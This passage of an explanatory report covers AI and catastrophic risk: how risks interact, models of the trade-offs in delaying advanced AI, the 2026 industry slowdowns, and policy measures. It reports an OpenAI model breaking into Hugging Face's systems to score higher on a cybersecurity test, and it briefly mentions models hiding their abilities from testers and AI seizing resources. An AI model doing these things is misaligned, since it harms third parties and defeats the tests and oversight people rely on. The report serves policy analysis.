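0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.28%

If AI doubles both rates, the average rises to 0.56%. More than a third of that risk falls in the shock years, which make up only a tenth of the time.

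| Assumption | Ordinary year | Shock year | Average | Share of risk in shock years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2% | 1% | 0.28% | 36% |
| AI doubles both rates | 0.4% | 2% | 0.56% | 36% |
| Food shocks become twice as common | 0.2% | 1% | 0.36% | 56% |
| AI halves the extra danger in shock years | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.24% | 25% |
| Food shocks no longer add any danger | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.20% | 10% |

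Breaking the link completely would reduce the starting risk by 29%, a large benefit from a policy that has nothing to do with weapons. But if AI had doubled both rates, breaking the link would only bring the average down from 0.56% to 0.4%, still well above the starting risk. Most of the danger would be in ordinary years, when only measures aimed at nuclear war itself could reduce it.

The example also assumes a very strong link, with the chance of nuclear war rising from 0.2% to 1%, an increase of 400%. Burke and colleagues expect warming by 2050 to increase group conflict by less than 10%, and a 10% increase would raise the chance of nuclear war only to 0.22%. A severe worldwide food shock would be far worse than the average warming they studied, so its effect could be larger, but there is no evidence that it would be 40 times as large.

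### Is everything connected?

Expert opinion suggests that most disasters stay local, even though it is easy to imagine a link between any two dangers. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), written for the UN's disaster office, surveyed specialists about 302 known hazards and identified only ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. These included pandemics, nuclear weapons, international wars and infrastructure failures. The report listed climate change and AI separately, as processes that could create other hazards or make them worse.

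The evidence for particular links varies enormously:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Heat or drought leads to conflict within a country | Measured in dozens of studies; often small, and dependent on local conditions |
| Export bans raise food prices elsewhere | Observed, including in 2010 |
| Warming causes harvests to fail in several regions at once | Modelled |
| Nuclear war causes famine in distant countries | Modelled, with a dispute over the amount of soot |
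| A food shock leads to war between nuclear powers | Plausible, but not measured |
| Institutions that share an AI model fail together | Plausible; other shared software has failed this way |
| AI-made fakes cause a military crisis to escalate | Plausible; a few incidents, none of which led to war |

Rivalry between great powers, including over AI, is probably one of the plausible links between these risks. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* describes a vicious circle in which economic confrontation weakens international institutions, and governments then feel they have less to lose from hostile acts. It concludes that this is making pandemics and climate change harder to manage. The slow progress on the Pandemic Agreement fits this account, but the report ranks risks by surveying what people fear, so its rankings can't show how strong the effect is.

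The links that researchers have measured can also be weakened. Burke and colleagues describe a job guarantee in rural India that weakened the connection between poor monsoons and rebel violence, probably because people with a secure income had less reason to fight. Irrigation had a similar effect in Indonesia. Cash payments in Mexico weakened the link between heat and murder, though the effect wore off within five years.

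AI could help such programmes reach the right people. During the pandemic, Togo's government used machine learning on satellite images and mobile phone records to find its poorest citizens and send them money. Researchers later found that this missed fewer people in need than choosing recipients by district would have. AI is less useful for predicting when violence will start. Mach and colleagues note that existing models are better at identifying countries at long-term risk than at forecasting whether fighting will break out in a particular place and time. That is a reason to favour steady support for vulnerable regions over plans that depend on a last-minute warning.

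Better harvest forecasts could also prevent a repeat of the 2010 crisis, after which the G20 countries set up a system to share data on crops and grain stocks, partly to keep governments from banning exports out of panic. AI can improve those estimates by combining satellite images with weather forecasts. Exporters have less reason to hoard grain if they know there is enough, but a predicted shortage might lead a nervous government to ban exports sooner. The forecasts would therefore work best alongside grain reserves and an agreement to keep exports moving.

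## Would delaying advanced AI raise or lower the total danger?

Delaying advanced AI would give researchers more time to make it safe, but it would also leave people exposed for longer to wars, epidemics and other dangers that a safe AI might reduce. Which effect is larger depends partly on facts, such as how quickly safety research produces useful results, and partly on whether ordinary deaths from age and illness count as a harm of delay.

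### Risks of a condition and risks of a transition

Nick Bostrom distinguishes *state risks*, which come from being in a certain condition, from *step risks*, which come from moving into a new one. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk. As long as nobody can deflect them, the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029, because there is another year in which one could hit. A step risk doesn't generally grow with time. If the danger lies in switching on the first superintelligent system, waiting ten years doesn't in itself make that more dangerous, and may make it safer if people use the time to prepare.

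Nuclear war is largely a state risk, since every year with missiles on alert brings another chance of a mistake. Losing control of a new AI system is the usual example of a step risk. The timing of AI is a hard problem because developing advanced AI might end some state risks.

AI also creates state risks. Once many people have a model that can help make a virus, the chance that someone will have misused it grows each year, even if newer models are delayed.

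### How much safer must a year's delay make AI?

Suppose that safe advanced AI would remove a yearly risk *b* from other causes, and that AI has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe when it arrives. If people wait *T* years, and both risks are small, then:

total risk ≈ *b* × *T* + *p*

Delaying AI by a year adds *b*, the yearly risk from other causes that AI would have removed, and subtracts however much that year's safety work reduces *p*, the risk from AI. The delay therefore lowers the total risk if *p* falls by more than *b* (more exactly, by more than *b* × (1 − *p*), because an AI that causes a catastrophe doesn't remove the other risks). Binder (2021) analyses the same trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

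The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave median estimates, assuming rapid AI progress, of 15% for any catastrophe by 2100 and 10% for one caused by AI. Treating the five-point difference as the risk from other causes and spreading it over about 75 years gives roughly 0.07 points a year. If advanced AI would remove all of that risk, a year's delay would break even by lowering the AI risk from 10% to 9.93%. Safety researchers would have to eliminate less than a hundredth of the AI risk in that year, which seems a modest requirement.

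The calculation is only a rough guide, because it subtracts medians and assumes that AI would remove all the remaining risk. The panel did not make that assumption, and the remaining risk is about as large when AI progress is slow. If AI removed half of it, the break-even cut would be 0.035 points. The fixed end date also makes delay look safer than it is, because postponing advanced AI by ten years pushes some of its risk past 2100. That lowers the figure for this century even if AI is no safer when it arrives.

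A higher estimate of the older dangers can reverse the answer. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, which the long peace doesn't rule out, and AI would end that danger. To lower the total danger, a year's delay would then have to cut AI risk by almost one percentage point, or about a tenth of the panel's estimate of that risk. Someone who thinks AI can do little about nuclear weapons, because states choose to keep them, should use a figure much lower than 1% for the yearly risk that AI would remove.

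*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that the best reason for speed is that superintelligence could protect people from other dangerous new technologies, such as synthetic biology. Using Toby Ord's estimates, it puts the risk from those technologies at about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. But it points out that people could develop protective technologies first, as Buterin proposes, without changing when superintelligence arrives. The other technologies would then be less dangerous, so delaying superintelligence would add less risk.

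### Counting everyone who dies during the wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is much less patient, because he counts deaths that no catastrophe causes. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that superintelligence could cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching raises life expectancy as long as

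(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone. Any risk below about 97% meets the condition. Bostrom compares the launch to heart surgery, which may kill a patient who would otherwise die soon anyway. The threshold depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, it would fall to about 33%.

Waiting becomes attractive once safety can improve. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the delay that gives people now alive the most expected years is:

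best delay = ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] ÷ *r*

Here *p* is the AI risk today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

The table applies this formula to a few cases. The last column is instead based on minimising the chance of a catastrophe. It uses the risk of 0.07% a year from the panel's figures and assumes that successful AI would remove all of that risk.

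| AI risk today | Yearly reduction in that risk | Best delay for people now alive | Best delay for avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | a tenth | none | 26 years |
| 20% | a tenth | 8 months | 32 years |
| 50% | a tenth | 9 years | 41 years |
| 10% | half | 1.6 years | 7 years |
| 50% | half | 4 years | 9 years |

The two columns differ so much because Bostrom's model counts a 2.5% loss for every year of waiting, about 36 times as much as 0.07%. That figure is too high for short delays because it spreads deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, while most people alive are young enough that their deaths lie decades away. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day. With that rate, the best delay in the first row rises from none to nearly five years. The long delays in the last column are also doubtful because they depend on safety research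 cutting the risk by a tenth every year for decades, which nobody can guarantee.

Bostrom's answer also depends on other assumptions. If people care less about years far in the future, a chance of living for centuries is worth less, which favours waiting unless life after AI would also be far more pleasant. A separate breakthrough against ageing would make a long wait less harmful. Giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor favours developing AI sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

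The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have an AI capable enough to be dangerous, when they can study the actual system and use it in their research. He suggests that progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, then fairly rapid for about a year, until the easier problems run out. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to reach this level of capability quickly and pause before full deployment. Developers would have to recognise when they had reached it and be able to stop there, which competition would make difficult.

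The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances (Häggström, *Full speed ahead*). The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, and Bostrom wrote in the LessWrong discussion of it that he would not endorse this as the correct view all things considered. If future generations count equally, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive, and even a small reduction in its probability could justify a long wait. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be best on that view.

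### What economic growth does to the risk

Economists add income to the comparison. In 2024 Charles Jones modelled a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the planner should run it depends very strongly on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer.

An invented example shows why. Suppose life at today's income has a value of 4, and AI would make everyone 100 times richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to the value of life (4 + ln *c*, where *c* is income relative to today), life would be worth 8.6, and people should accept up to a 54% chance of extinction to get it. If extra income loses its value faster (5 − 1/*c*), life would be worth 4.99 and the limit would be about 20%. Making people 1,000 times richer would raise the first limit to 63%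 but leave the second at about 20%, because under the second formula no amount of income can make life worth more than 5.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar divide in a model where growth itself raises the risk of extinction. The result depends on risk aversion, which measures how fast extra income loses its value and equals 1 in the first version of the example and 2 in the second. If risk aversion is above 1, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, especially when growth is faster. Jones found that the planner accepts far more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra income does.

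These models assume that stopping is safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops that assumption. In its simplest model, each level of technology carries its own yearly risk, so the total risk depends on how long the world spends at each level. For example, 50 years at 0.2% a year add up to a risk of about 9.5%. If the world passed through the same levels in 25 years, the risk would be about 4.9%. Stopping at today's level would keep today's yearly risk forever, which would make an eventual catastrophe certain.

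They also argue that danger could fall as a society grows richer. When it is poor, it accepts risky technologies because it badly needs the income. Later it has more to lose and can give up some consumption for safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have done. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that total risk is typically lowest when technology grows at some rate above zero, and that this rate could easily be high.

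Their argument is about speeding up technology in general, and they warn that it doesn't cover speeding up one technology without the others. Advanced AI could be such a case if it arrived before the institutions and safety methods needed to control it. The argument also changes for step risks, where developing a dangerous technology carries a one-time chance of catastrophe. Developing it sooner doesn't change that chance, but never developing it removes the risk. A delay helps if someone can make the technology safer in the meantime.

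The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge his objection that people have mostly asserted that it will, without giving a strong defence. They answer that rich societies buy safety, but this relies on governments choosing sensible policies, and the lapse of nuclear arms limits between two rich countries suggests that governments may not.

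If Thorstad is right, the arguments for and against delay are both weaker. AI would not bring lasting safety, so we would lose less by waiting for it. But humanity's future would also be shorter than people who want long delays tend to assume. At a steady risk of 1% a year, civilisation would last another 100 years on average. Preventing an AI catastrophe would save those 100 years rather than millions, so the interests of people alive today would matter more in the decision.

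### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

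That month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They want to be able to slow down later, but aren't asking anyone to slow down now. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, support such preparation because little would be lost if the danger proved exaggerated. Preparing is sensible while *p* is unknown, since tests of a much more capable system could quickly change the case for a delay.

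Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called in September for slower improvement of AI capabilities, despite his high hopes for AI in medicine. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He also objected to treating the odds of disaster as fixed, because they depend on how carefully people build AI. Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

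*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, largely because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimates for the two waiting periods refer to when AI could fully automate AI research, and assume that companies apply the waits throughout. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the AI Futures Project's own "Plan A", under which the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years.

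The table shows how much each delay would have to reduce AI risk to break even. One column uses the 0.07 points a year from the panel's figures. The other uses the 0.75% of people who die each year and assumes that successful AI would have saved them all, so its values are close to an upper limit.

| Measure | Estimated postponement | Break-even cut, counting catastrophes | Break-even cut, counting all deaths |
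|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days | 0.0005 points | 0.005 points |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 0.003 points | 0.03 points |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 0.01 points | 0.13 points |
| Pause in "Plan A" | about 2 years | 0.14 points | 1.5 points |

The short delays do very little harm, so even a very small benefit would justify them. Whether they bring that benefit depends on how people use the time. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, plans to move or hire more than 100 others, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If that work gets six weeks further ahead while dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later, the delay could be worth more than its length suggests.

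Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that only Anthropic knows when training was due to start, and that the company had already disclosed, in its October share prospectus, a delay of more than a month. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

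The deeper disagreement is about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is far too short to allow that alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If Lifland is right about the research, a two-month wait would leave most of the danger. If a year or two of work on the actual systems would be enough, as is possible in Bostrom's model, a long early pause could waste time that would be more useful later.

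ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have fewer new advances to copy. This makes a pause of a few months easier to justify without a treaty, but it doesn't give the United States several years to spare.

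A badly designed pause could also raise *p*. Bostrom worries that chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so AI capabilities would jump when it ended. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects, and strict worldwide enforcement could strengthen authoritarian governments. These dangers grow with the length of the pause and the force needed to maintain it, so they count more against "Plan A" than against a 14-day wait.

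People could keep using existing AI models during a pause on new ones. Semafor argues that today's AI could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped. The more current models can help with vaccines, clean energy and crisis warnings, the less people lose by waiting for stronger ones.

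## Can policy make AI reduce these dangers?

Delaying a dangerous technology makes the world safer only if people use the time to protect themselves. Nick Bostrom, who named differential technological development in 2002, argued that people could not stop a profitable technology for good but could change the order in which technologies arrive. Governments can speed up protective technologies with grants, purchases and early access, and slow dangerous ones with licences, secrecy or waiting periods.

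### One ability, two uses

AI is harder to classify as safe or dangerous than some other technologies, because the same ability can often be used to protect people or to harm them. An air filter doesn't help anyone spread a disease, and a solar panel can replace coal power without creating a new weapon. But a program that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair them or help a criminal break in. In such cases, governments can't favour a safe technology over a dangerous one and can only influence who gets the technology first.

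FAS therefore recommends spreading low-risk defensive tools widely, managing access to riskier ones, and giving the most dangerous ones only to trusted defenders. Early access helps little if defenders are slow to fix the flaws they find. Suppose hospitals and power companies get a flaw-finding program three months before criminals do. If they fix half of the remaining flaws each month, 12.5% will be left when the criminals get it, compared with 73% if they fix only a tenth each month. FAS accepts that restricting access also delays useful work, and wants officials to review the restrictions regularly and lift those no longer needed.

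Governments may also fail to recognise a dangerous ability in time. FAS describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may get it wrong if they act early but may be unable to correct course if they wait. In 2025, an OpenAI model passed a virology test, but forecasters gave the result much less weight than earlier forecasts had implied. A government that had tied a ban to that test would have relied on a poor signal, but one that waited for an actual epidemic would have acted too late. FAS suggests asking what evidence would count against any proposal, and whether that evidence would arrive in time to change course.

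### Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the first time China had said so jointly with the United States. Their statement is a political promise with no inspections or penalties, and it covers only the final decision, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it.

A year later, a UN General Assembly resolution went further, calling for human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any AI in it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 states voted for it, 44 abstained and nine voted against. The opponents included Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, which are six of the nine nuclear-armed states. Britain,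 France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, so they may have objected to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals rather than to the principle. Such resolutions are not legally binding.

In October 2026 India told the UN that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reported. At a meeting that December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

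Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would also cover conventional war, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put it in writing after the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

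Nobody can easily check such promises. Satellite images show missile silos but not the software in a command bunker, and a state could install a new program soon after inspectors left. An officer's formal approval is not enough to ensure human control. FAS thinks that control is meaningful only if people have the time, information, authority and training to overrule the machine. Governments could adopt procedures that support this, such as showing officers each sensor's readings separately. Each state has reason to follow such procedures whether or not its rivals do, because a false alarm could start a war that destroys it too.

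Crisis communication is easier to test, because officials can find out in peacetime whether someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries.

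Talks on conventional weapons have moved more slowly. In November 2026 a UN conference on weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human oversight ended with a promise of further talks within two years. About 100 countries had supported regulation, but Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

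### Screening orders for DNA

Checks on DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations later developed screening software that suppliers could choose to use.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy that carries penalties and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of the genetic code), report suspicious orders and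 keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised.

Compliance is unusually easy to check. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, will write the standards and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. But NIST will do this work only if it has the money, and a later president could revise the policy.

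The main gap is that the policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. If suppliers with 90% of the market screened every order, they would receive about nine in ten dangerous orders from people who chose a supplier at random, but far fewer from people who looked for one that didn't screen. The experts who thought strong safeguards would remove most of the added danger from AI had assumed a law requiring all DNA companies to screen orders, which the United States still lacks.

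Congress could create that duty. A Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has a similar bill. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American synthetic DNA companies in signing an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

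An American law could also affect suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep selling to American customers. That could spread screening without a treaty, though it would have little effect on suppliers that sell only in their own countries.

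### Safeguards on models and limits on data

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate filters that block suspicious conversations. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, outside testers can try to defeat these safeguards, and the developer can fix any weakness for every user at once.

The law specifies much less about how strong the safeguards must be. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. FAS considers them useful for gathering evidence, but not finished models for a federal law. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. It set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start fining them.

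Safeguards are much weaker for openly released models. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, they can remove its filters or train it further on dangerous material. No regulator can recall the copies, so any lasting protection has to be in the model before its release. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and its other abilities did not suffer. This kind of filtering makes misuse harder but does not prevent it, because the model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search tool.

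Models that design proteins or genomes learn from biological data rather than ordinary text. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data for its Evo 2 genome model, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further. Many genetic sequences are already public, so limits on data would work best for new and especially sensitive results.

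Congress is considering narrower bills from September 2026 that would treat systems holding genetic data as critical infrastructure and protect them from malicious actors, according to The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The bills wouldn't regulate which data AI developers may use for training.

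Governments can also restrict experiments that produce dangerous knowledge. In July 2026 the US government issued a policy that holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for assessing and reporting high-risk biology research. The director of the National Institutes of Health said that some research is too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

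### Electricity rules and public money for the climate

Regulators can meter electricity, so rules on data-centre power are easier to enforce than most rules on software. The European Union requires operators of all but small data centres to report their energy use. Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and in December 2025 the country's energy regulator decided that new ones must provide generation or storage to match their demand and, after a transition period, get 80% of their yearly electricity from new Irish renewables. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off large new data centres in an emergency.

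The Texas law aims to protect the grid and does not directly address emissions. The Irish rule does, but the generators that companies build on site may burn gas. In Texas, burning gas on site could cancel most of the benefit of a cleaner grid, so a climate rule should be based on the hourly emissions of the generators supplying a data centre. A carbon price would do the same for all other electricity users.

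Public money can support useful applications of AI. The US government launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and its priorities include nuclear fission and fusion. This could eventually matter a lot, but it mainly helps with discovery. Whether AI cuts or adds to emissions by 2035 depends largely on how many companies and building owners adopt tools that already exist. Grants for sensors, usable data and trained staff could therefore do more to cut emissions by then. Governments could measure the effect of these tools by installing them in some public buildings, chosen at random, and comparing those buildings' energy bills with the rest.

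### Testing, incident reports and secure models

Other measures apply to AI in general. One is outside testing, in which someone other than the developer checks a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain set up its AI Security Institute for this purpose in 2023. The US equivalent has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That is very little for the country where most of the leading developers are based. FAS also wants the government to have experts it can call on in a crisis, because ordinary hiring takes too long.

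Money would not solve every problem with testing. Even when testers find no dangerous ability in a model, they can't prove that it lacks one. The British institute said in November 2026 that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

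Incident reporting lets others learn from failures and near misses, as airlines learn from each other's. FAS proposes a national centre for such reports, and definitions that governments could share. Reports to Britain's cyber security agency show why definitions matter. The agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The count alone can't show whether attacks multiplied or organisations became quicker to suspect AI and report it.

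All the other measures depend on security. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply, just as if the developer had released the model openly. FAS proposes stricter security requirements for more capable models. Inspectors can check much of a developer's security by examining who has access and hiring people to attempt a break-in.

### The Manchester Compact

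On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed that the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails:

- people can direct AI systems, recognise when something is going wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
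- independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks
- AI serves the public, including through science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

The compact is still a proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026, and Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit in November 2027. He admitted the world couldn't wait that long to act.

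The parts on reporting and independent checks would be the easiest to verify, because a government can see whether a report arrived or an inspector got in. There is no agreed test of whether people can control a very capable system, so a promise of control could be interpreted in very different ways.

Earlier agreements suggest that governments are more willing to sign principles than rules. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 nations, including China and the United States, agreed to work towards shared responsibility for AI risks, but binding regulation was not among the goals, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. The G20 adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019. *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that they never described AI governance in terms of competition or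 rivalry. Turobov sees this as evidence that cooperation can survive political tension. But governments can easily agree to friendly wording that doesn't bind them, and the competition continued despite it.

The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition could stop the compact or reduce it to generalities. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Agreement is no easier to reach at the United Nations. In November 2026, one of its committees approved a resolution on the civilian governance of AI by only 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

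### Which measures help on several views of AI

FAS groups its recommendations into five pillars, which depend on skilled staff and technical knowledge inside government. It wants policies that remain useful whether AI turns out to be overrated, an ordinary technology or something far more powerful. The table compares the pillars under three of the four views of how AI policy should weigh these dangers.

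| Pillar | Force multiplier | Loss of control | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and early warning | Shows which attacks are getting easier | Could give early warning, unless models hide their abilities | Exposes exaggerated claims about AI |
| Controls on models and computing power | Keep dangerous tools from some attackers | Address the danger most directly | Bring little benefit |
| Rules for using AI in important institutions | Reduce mistakes and blind trust | Limit what a faulty system can reach | Stop agencies from relying on tools that don't work |
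| Advantage for defenders | Repairs weaknesses before attackers find them | Makes it harder for an AI to spread or seize resources | Improves ordinary security |
| Resilience | Limits the damage from an attack | Helps after a limited failure, but not after a lasting loss of control | Protects against natural disasters as well |

Resilience and rules for important institutions do well under every view of AI considered here. Hospitals with backup power and health agencies that can detect an outbreak would be worth having even if AI made no further progress. The value of controls on models depends much more on which view is right. These controls may still deserve priority, because a lasting loss of control would be so much worse than an unnecessary rule.

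Testing is useful only if somebody acts on the results. FAS warns of "dashboard theater", in which officials track many indicators without deciding what any of them should trigger. Governments could avoid this by announcing in advance which results would lead to which restrictions.

The pillars fit less well with the hope that AI will help end the older dangers. They include better medical countermeasures and AI for disease surveillance, but FAS's analysis covers biology, nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and military AI, not climate change. Someone with that hope would want another pillar, for getting useful inventions to the people who need them.

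### What earlier treaties suggest

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, and partly because the United States and the Soviet Union protected their allies. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Inspectors can check compliance because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be measured.

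The closest equivalents in AI to nuclear material are advanced chips and the large data centres that use them. Few companies can make the chips, and the data centres are visible from satellites. But better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, and copying a finished model is far easier than producing plutonium. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows the risk of unequal terms. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea left, and many members think the nuclear powers have broken their promise to disarm. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). States that are behind in AI might similarly reject an agreement that made the leaders' advantage permanent.

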